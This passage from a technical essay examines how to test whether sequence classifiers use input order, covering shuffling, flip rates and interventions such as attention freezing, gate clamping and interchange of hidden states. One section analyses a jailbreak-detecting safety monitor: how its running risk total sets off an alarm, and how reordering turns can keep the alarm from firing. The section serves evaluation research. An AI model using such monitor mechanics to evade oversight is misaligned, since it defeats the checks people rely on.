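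The test shows that this network depends on the arrangement of events. Aslam and colleagues also call event ordering informative, but that claim would need a comparison with a second network trained on shuffled records. They don't say whether each event kept its date. If the codes moved to new dates, the experiment changed the timing of events as well as their order, and the network uses timing explicitly.

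The network depended on order, but two models that used only whether each event had ever occurred performed better. In its original form, the network had an AUROC of 0.702 on the test patients, compared with 0.710 for a random forest and 0.733 for a logistic regression. Aslam and colleagues think that the risk of admission in this age group depends mostly on which conditions and medicines a patient has accumulated, and hardly on their sequence.

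### Fetal heart recordings

Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Surpass Domain-Specific Architectures for Cardiotocography*, compared models that read 20-minute recordings of a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions. The models had to separate normal pregnancies from those with a serious adverse outcome, such as stillbirth. For 2,500 test recordings, Wong and colleagues shuffled ten-second pieces, 120 in a full recording, and report the AUROC:

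| Model | Original order | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional encoder | 0.833 | 0.816 |
| Llama-8B, readings as text | 0.849 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3B, readings as text | 0.852 | 0.797 |
| NeuroFetalNet, built for fetal monitoring | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Mantis, pretrained on other time series | 0.824 | 0.705 |
| 1D SE-ResNet, built for fetal monitoring | 0.824 | 0.675 |
| Llama-1B on top of the convolutional encoder | 0.834 | 0.664 |
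| Moment, pretrained on other time series | 0.758 | 0.618 |

(For Mantis and the SE-ResNet, the paper elsewhere gives the score in the original order as 0.833.)

Wong and colleagues also masked random segments of the recordings, so the experiment doesn't test order alone. Even without the masking, shuffling would split a slow, minute-long change in heart rate into at least six scattered pieces and create sudden jumps where unrelated pieces meet. The researchers warn that shuffling may disturb statistical patterns unrelated to sequence, so they don't attribute the whole decline to lost order.

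They suggest that the text-based Llama models have small losses because these models rely on the range and variability of the heart rate, which shuffling preserves. The small convolutional encoder loses even less, probably because it averages its features over the entire recording before classifying, which discards most of the information about where each feature occurred. It isn't fully order-invariant, because its first filters cover about 14 seconds and so always reach across the joins between pieces.

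### An alarm that depends on order by itself

Safety monitors often apply a further rule to the scores of the turns, and a shuffle can change the alarm through that rule alone. The monitor that Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, propose is a good example. Before each reply of a language model, it takes the model's internal state and converts it into a risk score for that point in the conversation. It then keeps a running total,

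Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where Λₜ is the risk score expressed as log-odds and κ is the average of that value in harmless conversations. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. If the total is high but still below the threshold, a small transformer simulates harmful and harmless continuations, and the monitor raises an early alarm if they lead to sufficiently different totals.

On XGuard-Train, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.908 with conversations in their original order. It raised false alarms on 7.9% of harmless conversations and warned an average of 1.11 turns before the language model complied. Five monitors that judge each turn independently scored between 0.650 and 0.818. Yan and colleagues matched harmful and harmless conversations by topic, so that a monitor would have to rely on how a conversation develops. Even with this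 matching, the comparison between monitors doesn't isolate the effect of order, because only theirs reads the language model's internal state and adds up evidence over turns.

Ignoring the simulated continuations, suppose three turns contribute −2, +1.5 and +1.5 to the running total, and the alarm threshold is 2.5. In this order, the total goes from 0 to 1.5 to 3.0 and sets off the alarm. If the harmless turn comes between the two risky ones, with all three scores unchanged, the total goes from 1.5 to 0 to 1.5 and there is no alarm.

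In the actual monitor, shuffling would change the scores too, because the language model has read a different conversation by the time it reaches each turn. A developer who shuffles turns and records only the alarm can't separate the effect of the changed scores from the classifier's own response to order. Recording each turn's risk score as well would show how large that response is.

### What varies with the model, the task and the data

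Two models can perform almost equally well on the same data but differ greatly in how much performance they lose when it is shuffled. On the Retail dataset of Osin and colleagues, the transformer has an accuracy of 0.536 and ConvTran, a model designed for time series, has 0.534. With shuffling at test time, the transformer loses 0.09% of its accuracy and ConvTran loses 29.02%. On the fetal recordings, the convolutional encoder scores 0.833 and loses 0.017 after shuffling, while the same kind of encoder with Llama-1B on top scores 0.834 and loses 0.170.

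In both pairs, one model hardly reacts to the shuffle, which shows that the other's score can be reached with little use of input order. The large drops are therefore evidence about how ConvTran and the Llama hybrid work, but almost no evidence about whether customers' ages or fetal outcomes depend on sequence. They also don't indicate that these two models are better.

Retraining a model on shuffled text is more informative about the task. Ghosal and colleagues report results for emotions and dialogue acts in DailyDialog, using the same conversations and type of model, so only the labels differ. Reading the other turns improves the F1 score for emotions by 3.4 points, and a model trained and tested on shuffled conversations keeps 2.8 of them. For dialogue acts, the other turns add 3.9 points, and the shuffled model keeps only 1.1. The gains are small, so the shares kept are imprecise, but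 the difference is in the expected direction, because a sad conversation is recognisably sad in any order, while a reply is easier to identify as an answer when the question comes right before it.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the data. When Osin and colleagues trained a GRU on shuffled sequences without timestamps, it lost 16% of its accuracy at recognising electrical devices but none at predicting a customer's age group. The models that Ghosal and colleagues retrained on shuffled conversations fell between these extremes, losing 0.6 to 5.4 points when labelling single turns. A label for a whole conversation, such as whether a threat remains unresolved, could depend much more on order, so the loss after retraining would have to be measured on that label.

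## Why a flip rate does not show how order is used

A developer who finds that shuffling changes a fifth of a monitor's labels may conclude that the monitor reasons about the course of a conversation. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The label often changes when the turns change places.
2. So the model's output depends on the order of the turns.
3. So the model relies on order when it labels real conversations.
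4. So the model works out how the turns relate to each other, for example whether an apology answers a threat.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound, even with a single flip, if the model is deterministic and the shuffle changed only the order. The next two steps also need assumptions that the flip rate does not support. The step to real conversations assumes that the model treats shuffled conversations much as it treats real ones, and the step to reasoning assumes that no simpler use of order would produce the same flips.

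### Conversations that nobody would have

*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) includes a Wikipedia discussion in which one editor asks what a passage refers to and another replies, "No. It refers to 2007-2011 Belgian political crisis". If shuffling puts the reply first, it answers a question that nobody has asked yet. Random shuffling breaks nearly all such links. In a discussion of any length, on average fewer than one comment is still directly followed by the comment that originally came next. A classifier may therefore change its label because the discussion has become incoherent, regardless of what the original order was.

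The grammar classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested rejected most of the scrambled sentences, correctly reacting to their incoherence. A jailbreak monitor could learn to react to incoherence by accident. If the jailbreaks in its training data often change topic abruptly, shuffling a harmless conversation may flip its label to jailbreak. We would learn little from such flips about how the monitor labels coherent conversations.

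Statisticians have a general version of this objection. A common way to measure how much a model depends on one input is to shuffle that input's values among the people in the data and see how much the predictions worsen. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this can be highly misleading when the inputs depend on each other. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. It has to extrapolate to pregnant men because it has no data on them.

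Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs, five of them with equal weights, plus a little noise. When two of those five were strongly correlated, the shuffling test ranked them above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger weight. The ranking was correct when all the inputs were independent. A linear model gave the correct ranking in both cases, so the error requires both a flexible model and dependent inputs.

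These results apply to shuffled turns only by analogy, because shuffling reorders the turns within one conversation rather than exchanging values between people. But the analogy is close, because turns depend heavily on earlier turns and the models that process them are flexible.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that when someone changes the input to a single trained model and its output changes, the new input undoubtedly caused the change. A flip on a garbled conversation is in this sense a real effect of the reordering. But they object that the model never learned to handle such inputs in training, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting values. In their example, a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If a researcher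 replaces the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training, the model's prediction can't reflect anything it learned about that symbol.

A developer can train the same classifier several times from different starting values and compare which conversations flip when shuffled. If the copies agree on the original conversations but differ in which ones flip when shuffled, the flips mostly reflect chance differences in training.

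### Retraining, altered training data and natural reorderings

To avoid extrapolation, Hooker and Mentch recommend training a second model without the input, or with its values shuffled, and comparing it with the original. Each model then makes predictions only for data like its own training data. But as with the retraining designs described earlier, this comparison measures how useful the input is for the task, and the original model may use the input differently.

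Hase and colleagues used a single model and added altered inputs to its training data, pairing every training text with a copy that had the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the model much more robust to missing words.

The same method would be a mistake for order when the labels depend on order. Shuffling N,T,A can produce N,A,T, which should have the opposite label. Keeping the old label would train the model to ignore the order that the developer wants to test. The shuffled copies would need new labels, and many of them would have no sensible label.

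A third approach stays close to real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, warn that free shuffling can create "impossible data", such as retired children. One of their methods predicts each input from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. They first convert the inputs to a normal scale, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new data follow the same distribution as the original if the inputs' dependence has a standard form called a Gaussian copula.

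Conversations rarely allow such a clean test, but a developer can still restrict the test to turns that could have come in either order. For example, N,T,A and N,A,T both read naturally. A developer could also move a remark that nobody answers, which leaves the replies intact. In medical records, a developer could look for real patients who had the same two events in opposite orders, though these patients may also differ in other ways.

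Restricted changes also alter less of the word order. When Pham and colleagues swapped just two nouns, fewer labels flipped on each of the six tasks than when they shuffled every word. This could be because the sentences stayed grammatical, or because most words stayed in place.

### Alarms that disappear

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used both a restricted shuffle and retraining. Their model, CRAFT, is a recurrent network that reads an online discussion comment by comment and raises an alarm when it predicts a personal attack. They took discussions in which the first alarm came at the third comment or later and shuffled only the comments before the one that triggered it. About a fifth of the alarms on Wikipedia and 12% of those on Reddit disappeared. A model that only counts words kept all its forecasts, as expected, because shuffling does not change the counts.

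The experiment tested whether CRAFT ignores order and showed that it doesn't. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A first alarm comes when the score has just risen above the threshold. Many of these scores were therefore probably close to it, and even a weak response to order could cancel the alarm.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then shuffled the comments in pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on Reddit. The Wikipedia drop is very small, about 13 of roughly 840 test discussions. More alarms had disappeared on Wikipedia, but accuracy fell more on Reddit without order, so a higher flip rate evidently doesn't mean that order is more useful.

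The CRAFT paper concludes that the model makes effective use of the dynamics of a conversation, but leaves open which features of the order the model uses. The shuffle rules out a model that considers only the latest comment, but not one that gives more weight to the more recent of the earlier comments, treats the opening comment differently, or reacts when replies are separated from the comments they answer.

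### Five rules that flip the same label

Even if every reordering reads naturally, different uses of order can produce the same flips. Take five rules for deciding whether hostility is unresolved:

- **Recency:** Count a threat as +1, an apology as −1 and a neutral remark as 0. Multiply each value by the turn's position and answer "unresolved" if the sum is positive.
- **Last turn:** Answer "unresolved" if the last turn is a threat.
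- **Adjacency:** Answer "resolved" only if an apology comes directly after the threat.
- **Trend:** Answer "unresolved" if the last turn is more hostile than the first, using the same three values.
- **Precedence:** Answer "unresolved" if no apology comes anywhere after the threat.

All five rules output "resolved" for N,T,A and "unresolved" for N,A,T. The recency, trend and precedence rules change output on the same three of the five other orderings of N,T,A, so each has a flip rate of 60%. The last-turn rule has a flip rate of 40% and the adjacency rule 80%. The adjacency rule therefore appears to depend most on order, although it misclassifies T,N,A.

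Restricted shuffles can separate these rules. In each pair below, only a neutral remark moves, so the correct label stays the same:

| Before | After | Only rule that changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, T, N | A, N, T | Last turn |
| T, A, N | T, N, A | Adjacency |
| N, A, T, N | A, N, T, N | Trend |
| N, A, A, T | A, A, N, T | Recency |

For example, a developer can use either of the last two pairs to tell the recency rule from the trend rule. The precedence rule never changes its answer in this table. If a model also keeps its label in all four pairs but changes it between N,T,A and N,A,T, it behaves like the precedence rule on these examples.

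Testing whether the first turn has a special role requires another pair, such as T,A,N and N,T,A. This change in order affects the output of a rule that checks whether the conversation opens with a threat, but not the output of any of the five rules above. The result for the recency pair also depends on the exact weights. If the weights rise less steeply with position, the two apologies may outweigh the threat in both orders, so a developer should vary the number of apologies and neutral remarks.

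Randomly shuffling a long conversation simultaneously changes the last turn, which turns are next to each other, which turns come before others, and the trend across turns. The flip rate can't show which of these changes affected the prediction.

### A control that should have lost nothing

Shuffling shouldn't affect an order-invariant control, and it didn't affect the word-counting model in the CRAFT experiment. But it did affect a similar control in the SafeDream paper. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compare three networks for modelling how a conversation develops, and report the AUROC before and after shuffling:

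| Turn order | MLP | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.517 | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| Shuffled | 0.410 | 0.608 | 0.633 |
| Loss | 0.107 | 0.248 | 0.275 |

The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that, according to Yan and colleagues, processes each turn independently. They conclude from its near-chance score that single turns are not enough to detect these attacks, and they take the drop in the transformer's score after shuffling as confirmation that it relies on temporal structure. But if a model scores each turn separately and then takes the average or the maximum, shuffling can't change the result, so the MLP's score should not have dropped at all.

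The loss could come from how the turn scores were reduced to one score for the conversation, a step Yan and colleagues don't describe for the MLP. SafeDream's running total depends on order, as the earlier example showed, and so would a score taken only from the last turn.

The inputs could also explain it. SafeDream's state for each turn comes from a language model that has read the whole conversation up to that point, so even a "single" state contains history. Furthermore, each input to the transformer joins the state from the previous turn to the user's current message. If the MLP received the same inputs, it saw parts of two neighbouring turns at a time. The effect of shuffling would then depend on what exactly Yan and colleagues shuffled, and they say only that they shuffled the "turn order":

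| What they might have shuffled | What the MLP would receive | Could its score change with symmetric pooling? |
|---|---|---|
| The text, before the language model read it | New states | Yes |
| The stored states and messages, before joining them | Old states and messages in new pairs | Yes |
| The joined inputs | The same inputs in a new order | No |

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The dataset has 30,695 jailbreaks, so each of the five test folds should contain about 6,100, with a similar number of harmless conversations. With that many examples, a guessing model's AUROC would usually stay within about 0.01 of 0.5. Differences between training runs could be larger, and the paper reports no spread for the MLP. For the three methods with a reported spread, the standard deviation across folds is between 0.006 and 0.012.

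The direction of the change is also strange. A model that lost information would move towards an AUROC of 0.5, but the MLP fell from 0.517 to 0.410. Reversing its ranking of the shuffled conversations would give 0.590, which is better than its original score. The shuffle apparently made it rank harmless conversations above jailbreaks more often than the reverse, which suggests a systematic effect somewhere in the pipeline.

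Another result in the paper is evidence against the claim that single turns are not enough. Yan and colleagues also removed the transformer from the monitor, which they say reduces it to single-turn classification. This version still caught 83.0% of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 9.8% of harmless conversations. If the alarm depends on one score crossing a threshold, those two figures imply an AUROC of at least about 0.75. This version may perform well because each state already contains history.

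Without knowing why the MLP lost 0.107, we can't tell how much of the transformer's loss has the same cause. Subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't tell us, because a model close to chance has little performance to lose. A better control would score each joined input separately, average the scores, and then shuffle only the joined inputs. Any change beyond rounding error would mean the test is faulty.

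### When few labels flip

A classifier can also have a low flip rate even though it uses order. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if a threat follows the last apology, or if anyone writes "this isn't over". In a conversation with both signs, the phrase keeps the alarm on however the turns are arranged, so the test does not detect the monitor's rule about order.

Pham and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" as positive with a score of 1.00 and gave three scrambled versions the same score. One word may be enough to determine the label in such cases. In their review data, the polarity of a single salient word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time. In tasks with two texts, they found parts of the models that matched similar words across the texts regardless of position.

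A confident classifier can also respond to word order without its label flipping. Shuffling the words lowered the film-review classifiers' mean confidence only from 0.99 to 0.96. But on the log-odds scale, where a classifier's final layer adds up its evidence, that drop is as large as one from 0.70 to 0.36, which would flip the label.

A flip rate may also be low because few labels in the data depend on order. If reordering can change the correct label in only 2% of conversations, a perfect classifier has a flip rate of at most 2%, even though it uses order correctly whenever order matters.

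### Remembering the order of a shuffled novel

A model can even stay accurate after shuffling because it tracks order well. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They showed each model two 50-word passages from the novel and asked which had come first. Accuracy rose with the distance between the passages and reached at least 70% for those far apart. People who had recently read the book showed a similar pattern.

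Pink and colleagues then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked the same kind of question about the shuffled text. Accuracy stayed about the same, with no statistically significant difference at any distance.

This result suggests that the models use order, because the correct answer depends on the new order of the text. In a sentiment task, the same result might suggest that they ignore it. If the shuffle moves a passage from the last chapter to near the beginning, that passage now counts as coming first. The plot no longer helps, so the models must have kept track of the order in which they received the text. A random shuffle reverses the order of two passages from different blocks half the time. A model with perfect memory would therefore change half its answers on such pairs while its accuracy stayed at 100%.

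Pink and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In each model, one attention head stored a position signal while the model read the novel and retrieved it when the passages reappeared in the question. They identified the signal using a list of random nouns, so it doesn't depend on a story. Removing it while the model reread the two passages lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%. In the smaller model, amplifying it raised accuracy by up to 9%.

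In smaller experiments, the researchers found similar heads in two other language models. But their main task is a direct question about order, and they say the mechanism's effect on other tasks remains unclear. A language model that labels conversations might contain the same signal without using it to determine whether a threat is still unresolved.

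## Interventions and the evidence needed for a claim of reasoning

Pink and colleagues connected a position signal to their models' answers by removing the signal and seeing accuracy fall. This is an intervention, in which researchers set an internal value of the model by hand and observe the output. Shuffling the turns can't show which part of the model caused a prediction to flip, because it changes the input and nearly every internal value with it. To narrow down the cause in a sequence classifier, a developer can hold the attention weights fixed while reordering the turns, do the same with the gates, or copy part of a hidden state from one conversation into another.

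### Freezing the attention weights

Order can affect an attention model's label through the attention weights or through the vectors that the model multiplies by them. To separate the two effects, the developer runs the model on the original conversation and records its weights. The developer then runs the model on the shuffled conversation, letting it compute new vectors but replacing its new weights with the recorded ones.

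There are two ways to put the weights back. Kept by turn, the threat's weight follows the threat to its new place. Kept by position, the weight of the second place stays there, whichever turn now occupies it. The results for three models from earlier sections are:

| Model | N,T,A | N,A,T, own weights | N,A,T, weights kept by turn | N,A,T, weights kept by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding, no positions | 0.43, unresolved | 0.43, unresolved | 0.43, unresolved | −0.43, resolved |
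| Positions affect the weights | 0.23, resolved | 0.61, unresolved | 0.23, resolved | −0.23, resolved |
| Bidirectional encoder | −0.92, resolved | +0.96, unresolved | +0.96, unresolved | +0.92, unresolved |

(The model with position-dependent weights outputs "unresolved" above 0.5, and the other two above 0.)

When positions affect the attention weights, reordering the turns no longer changes the label if each turn keeps its original weight, so order must have affected the label through the weights. The reverse experiment confirms this. If the developer leaves the turns in the order N,T,A but gives each one its weight from N,A,T, the score rises to 0.61 and the label changes. With the bidirectional encoder, reordering the turns still changes the label even if each turn keeps its original weight, because the hidden states carry the order.

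Keeping each weight at its original position is harder to interpret. In the order-invariant model, it creates a flip that the model would never produce itself, because the apology receives the threat's weight of 0.67. This version is mainly useful for checking whether the weights follow a fixed profile, such as one that always gives the most weight to the last turn. If they do, the model's own weights after the shuffle will match the recorded ones at every position, and overwriting them will change nothing.

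If the label still flips when the attention weights are frozen, the weights may still play a part. The weights and the vectors may each carry enough information to change the label, in which case freezing either one alone leaves the flip intact. The developer should therefore also freeze the vectors and let the weights change. In a model with several attention layers, freezing only the last one still lets the others add order information to the vectors. The frozen weights also come from a different conversation, so the final layer may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

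### Clamping the gates

To test a gate, the developer fixes each of its dimensions at that dimension's average over many conversations. Comparing accuracy and flip rate before and after this change shows how much the model depends on the gate responding to the input.

For the GRU with a constant update gate of 0.2, clamping the gate to its average changes nothing. Yet the model's use of order depends entirely on the recency weighting that this gate produces. An unchanged result therefore shows only that the gate doesn't need to vary. A more informative test sets the gate to 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at the first three turns, which makes the state a plain average of the turns. N,T,A and N,A,T then both end at 0, and the flip disappears.

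Clamping to the average can also create an order effect that the model didn't have. In the LSTM whose apologies erase threats, the forget gate is 0.1 at an apology and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.7 over N, T and A. Across the six orderings of these turns, two different clamps give very different results:

| Forget gate | Orderings labelled correctly | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by the network | 6 of 6 | 60% |
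| Clamped to its average, 0.7 | 5 of 6 | 53% |
| Clamped to 1 | 3 of 6 | 0% |

With the gate at 0.7, the cell loses 30% of its contents at every turn, so a threat drops below the threshold of 0.5 after two more turns of any kind. The clamped network follows a completely different rule, but this is hard to detect from its accuracy and flip rate. A developer who tried only this clamp might conclude that the gate's response to apologies barely matters. The change is visible in the conversation T,N,N, where the original network outputs "unresolved" and the clamped one outputs "resolved" although nobody has apologised. Clamping the gate to 1 instead stops the erasing without adding any fading, and shows that the network has no other way to use order.

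A large drop in accuracy may just mean that the clamp has damaged the network, for example by pushing the cell to values it never reached in training. A developer can check for this by measuring the drop on conversations whose label doesn't depend on order. As another control, the developer can replace the gate values with those from a different conversation instead of an average, which keeps each value realistic even if the combination is not.

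### Copying part of a hidden state

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits the third experiment, the *interchange intervention*, to work by Geiger and colleagues that began with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It compares a network with an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe it in terms of a base input and a source input. For two conversations that differ only in order, the steps are:

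1. Run the network on the base, N,T,A, and store its hidden state hᵇ.
2. Run it on the source, N,A,T, and store its hidden state hˢ.
3. Replace one component of the base state with the source's value, which gives (h₁ᵇ, …, hᵢˢ, …, h_dᵇ).
4. Continue the base run from this mixed state and read the label.
5. Make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same label.

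The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the replacement.

Copying part of a recurrent network's state from one sequence to another can test whether the network uses that part. Copying the complete state is uninformative because the network's later behavior depends on the past only through that state, so the copy must reproduce the source's label. In the three-number state from the first section, only the third number differs between N,T,A and N,A,T. If copying that number changes the label, the final layer uses it.

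A copied component can have more than one possible meaning, and adding turns helps to tell them apart. For example, a component that is 0 after N,T,A and 1 after N,A,T could record that a threat is still unanswered, or only that the last turn was a threat. To test this, the developer copies the 1 into the base run and gives the network another neutral remark. If the component records an unanswered threat, the label should be "unresolved". If it records only the last turn, the neutral remark resets it and the label should be "resolved". Adding a threat or an apology instead would not distinguish the two meanings, because the expected label would be the same under both.

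An overall accuracy of 90% can hide a systematic failure, such as frequent disagreement on conversations with two threats despite perfect agreement on those with one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every replacement gives the predicted result.

### Replacements that work for the wrong reason

Researchers rarely know in advance which component to copy, so they usually search for a direction in the hidden state that gives the best agreement with the algorithm. This search can succeed even on a network that doesn't carry out the algorithm.

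Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, p and q. The value of p is −1 for N,T,A and +1 for N,A,T. The final layer uses only q, which is −0.5 in both cases, so the network always outputs "resolved". If the search selects the diagonal between p and q, copying the value of the source, N,A,T, along that diagonal moves the state of N,T,A from (−1, −0.5) to (0, +0.5). The label changes to "unresolved", just as it would if the network had compared the threat with the apology.

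Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that if two such directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough, some invertible linear map will make the network pass the test. They also produced the effect in Pythia-1b, a small language model. After they trained the replacement, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are", although a competent model of English has no such rule.

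That case is easy to dismiss because the model doesn't normally behave this way, but their second case is more troubling. Llama 3.1 8B is 99.1% accurate on two-digit additions, and a plausible hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of its state where replacing the value had the predicted effect, such as changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted that part, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random parts of the same size. The model apparently didn't need it much for addition. They acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing components, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

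The altered state is often one that the model never reaches by itself. In the two-number example, no conversation produces p = 0. Rejecting such states may not catch every parasite feature, because Sutter and colleagues warn that the model may reach the altered state from other inputs. They suggest examining the geometry. When they repeated the procedure on real agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also steered the verb. In the parasitic cases, the separating and steering directions were at right angles.

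Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which the distinguishing direction normally has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false, because a faithful representation may overlap with it. Sutter and colleagues accept that point but argue that joining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful in any case.

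### Removing what a probe can read

Deleting information tests whether a model needs it. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ORDO* with language models that answer questions about videos. They trained the models to recognise kinds of motion, such as speeding up and slowing down, that can't be identified from unordered frames, then tested them on 164 real clips.

Before training, the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B encoded a property that depends on order. A linear probe could tell from them whether an object was speeding up or slowing down, with an accuracy of up to 84%. But when the model had to choose between the two answers, it was right only 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After training, the model chose correctly in 90% of cases, and the probe could read the property from the state that produces the answer.

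Luan and colleagues tested whether the trained model answers by using what the probe reads. They removed the direction that the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this for up to 16 directions. They chose the directions on one half of the source videos and tested the model on the other half, then swapped the halves. Across three models, removing these directions changed accuracy on the 164 questions by at most 1.2 points, or two questions. Removing random directions changed it by at most 0.6 points, or one question.

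The signal that a linear probe can read is therefore not the only basis for the models' choices. Luan and colleagues say the result fits redundant encoding, or nonlinear encoding that a linear probe misses. They removed the directions only from the state at the answer position, so the models may also have recovered the information from the states of the video frames. A developer who repeats the experiment should train a new, more flexible probe after the removal. If that probe still recovers the property, the test has removed only one copy of the information and can't show whether the model uses the rest.

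Removal gives a clearer result when the information is concentrated in a few places. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, switched off the units of an LSTM one at a time and tested whether it still matched verbs with distant subjects. They found that the model relied mostly on two units, one for singular and one for plural. These units store a property of an earlier word and do not compare which event came first, but the same procedure could find a unit that stores an unanswered threat, if a classifier has one.

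### What reasoning about order would mean

A claim of reasoning has to name a relation. For the running example, let the rule be that hostility is unresolved if a threat has no apology after it, and that one apology settles all the threats before it. A classifier that reasons about order in this sense should meet four conditions:

1. When a reordering changes the correct label, the classifier's label changes accordingly.
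2. When a reordering leaves the correct label unchanged, the classifier's label stays the same.
3. The classifier follows the rule with new wording, in longer conversations and with more threats and apologies than in training.
4. Changing the internal value that stores the relation changes the label as the rule predicts, including after further turns.

The first condition requires the label to change to the right answer, which a flip rate doesn't measure when there are more than two options. Luan and colleagues played clips backwards for 457 questions whose answers have an opposite under reversal. After training, two models chose the opposite answer in 54.5% and 47.3% of cases, up from 19.9% and 25.8%. This is much better evidence about direction than the drop in accuracy they also found when they shuffled the frames.

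The GRU with an update gate of 0.2 computes a fading average. It passes the swap test, because it gives N,T,A and N,A,T their correct, opposite labels. For T,T,A, the state is 0.20 after the first threat, 0.36 after the second, and 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.2 = +0.088 after the apology, so the model outputs "unresolved" although the apology comes last. It fails the rule here because it weighs two threats against one apology instead of checking what came after the threats.

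| Condition | Test | Result for the fading average |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes when it should | N,T,A becomes N,A,T | Passes |
| Label stays when it should | T,T,N,N,A becomes N,N,T,T,A | Fails: "resolved" becomes "unresolved" |
| Rule holds at new lengths | All sequences of N, T and A with three, four and five turns | 93%, 88% and 84% correct |
| Copied state has the predicted effect | Copy the state after T,T into another run, then add an apology | Fails: the score is +0.088 |

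The failures are easy to miss in short conversations. Of the 27 three-turn sequences of N, T and A, the fading average gets only T,T,A and A,A,T wrong. Copying states can also miss the failures if the pair is poorly chosen. Copying the state after N,A,T into N,T,A and adding any one turn always gives the label that the rule predicts, so a developer who tried only this pair would find no fault.

The LSTM that erases threats after an apology does better. Its cell ends at 0.2 for T,T,A, below the threshold of 0.5. But an apology erases only 90% of the cell's value, so after six threats and an apology the cell still holds 0.6 and the LSTM gives the wrong label.

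Whether that failure should count against a claim of reasoning is partly a matter of degree. Hupkes and colleagues trained their arithmetic networks on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested them on every length up to nine. The GRU also worked on lengths it had not seen, though its accuracy fell somewhat as expressions grew longer. They think this is to be expected of a network that approximates their cumulative strategy. Requiring perfect accuracy at every length would rule out such networks, and probably most people. The pattern of errors is more informative. The LSTM fails only when there are far more threats than usual, while the fading average already fails at two threats and one apology, where the rule is just as simple to apply as before.

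### Classifiers trained on a planted rule

A developer can't easily tell whether an explanation of a real monitor is correct, because nobody knows how the monitor works. Arras and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks on known sums and differences. A developer can similarly generate conversations, label them by a known rule and train a classifier on them. An explanation method that can't recover the relevant turns, or their relation, in this test deserves little trust on real data.

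However, a classifier may learn a different rule from the one in the labels. If training covered only three-turn conversations, a classifier could learn to compute the fading average and still label 25 of the 27 possible sequences correctly. An explanation that described it as checking for a later apology would match the planted rule but be wrong about the classifier. The developer therefore has to test the classifier on cases like T,T,A before using it to judge explanations. Hand-built networks like Hao's avoid this problem, but they may not resemble trained ones.

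Luan and colleagues planted shortcuts as well as rules in one version of their training data, tying clip length to whether an object sped up or slowed down and adding similar hints to other questions. With these hints, a classifier that ignored frame order could identify speed changes with 100% accuracy, compared with 40% without them. Qwen3.5-9B scored 48.8% on clean test clips before training, 65.7% after training on the version with hints, and 81.1% after training on the clean version instead. The model could still learn part of the skill from the version with hints because some of its questions required frame order.

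They also say that in data without such shortcuts, the unordered frames must have the same distribution under both labels. In the running example, a developer could meet this condition by pairing every resolved conversation with an unresolved one that contains the same turns. No order-invariant classifier can then do better than guessing. A simple use of order can still work, though. For example, N,T,A and N,A,T form such a pair, and the last-turn rule classifies both correctly.

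### Different mechanisms, same tests

Two classifiers can perfectly follow a rule that depends on whether the latest threat comes after the latest apology, but compute it differently. One might keep a flag that every threat sets and every apology clears. The other might store the positions of the latest threat and the latest apology and compare them. The two always agree on the label, so reordering a conversation can't distinguish them. An intervention might distinguish them, because only the second stores a position that a developer could copy from another run. But a trained network's components aren't labelled, and a search may find parts that fit both descriptions.

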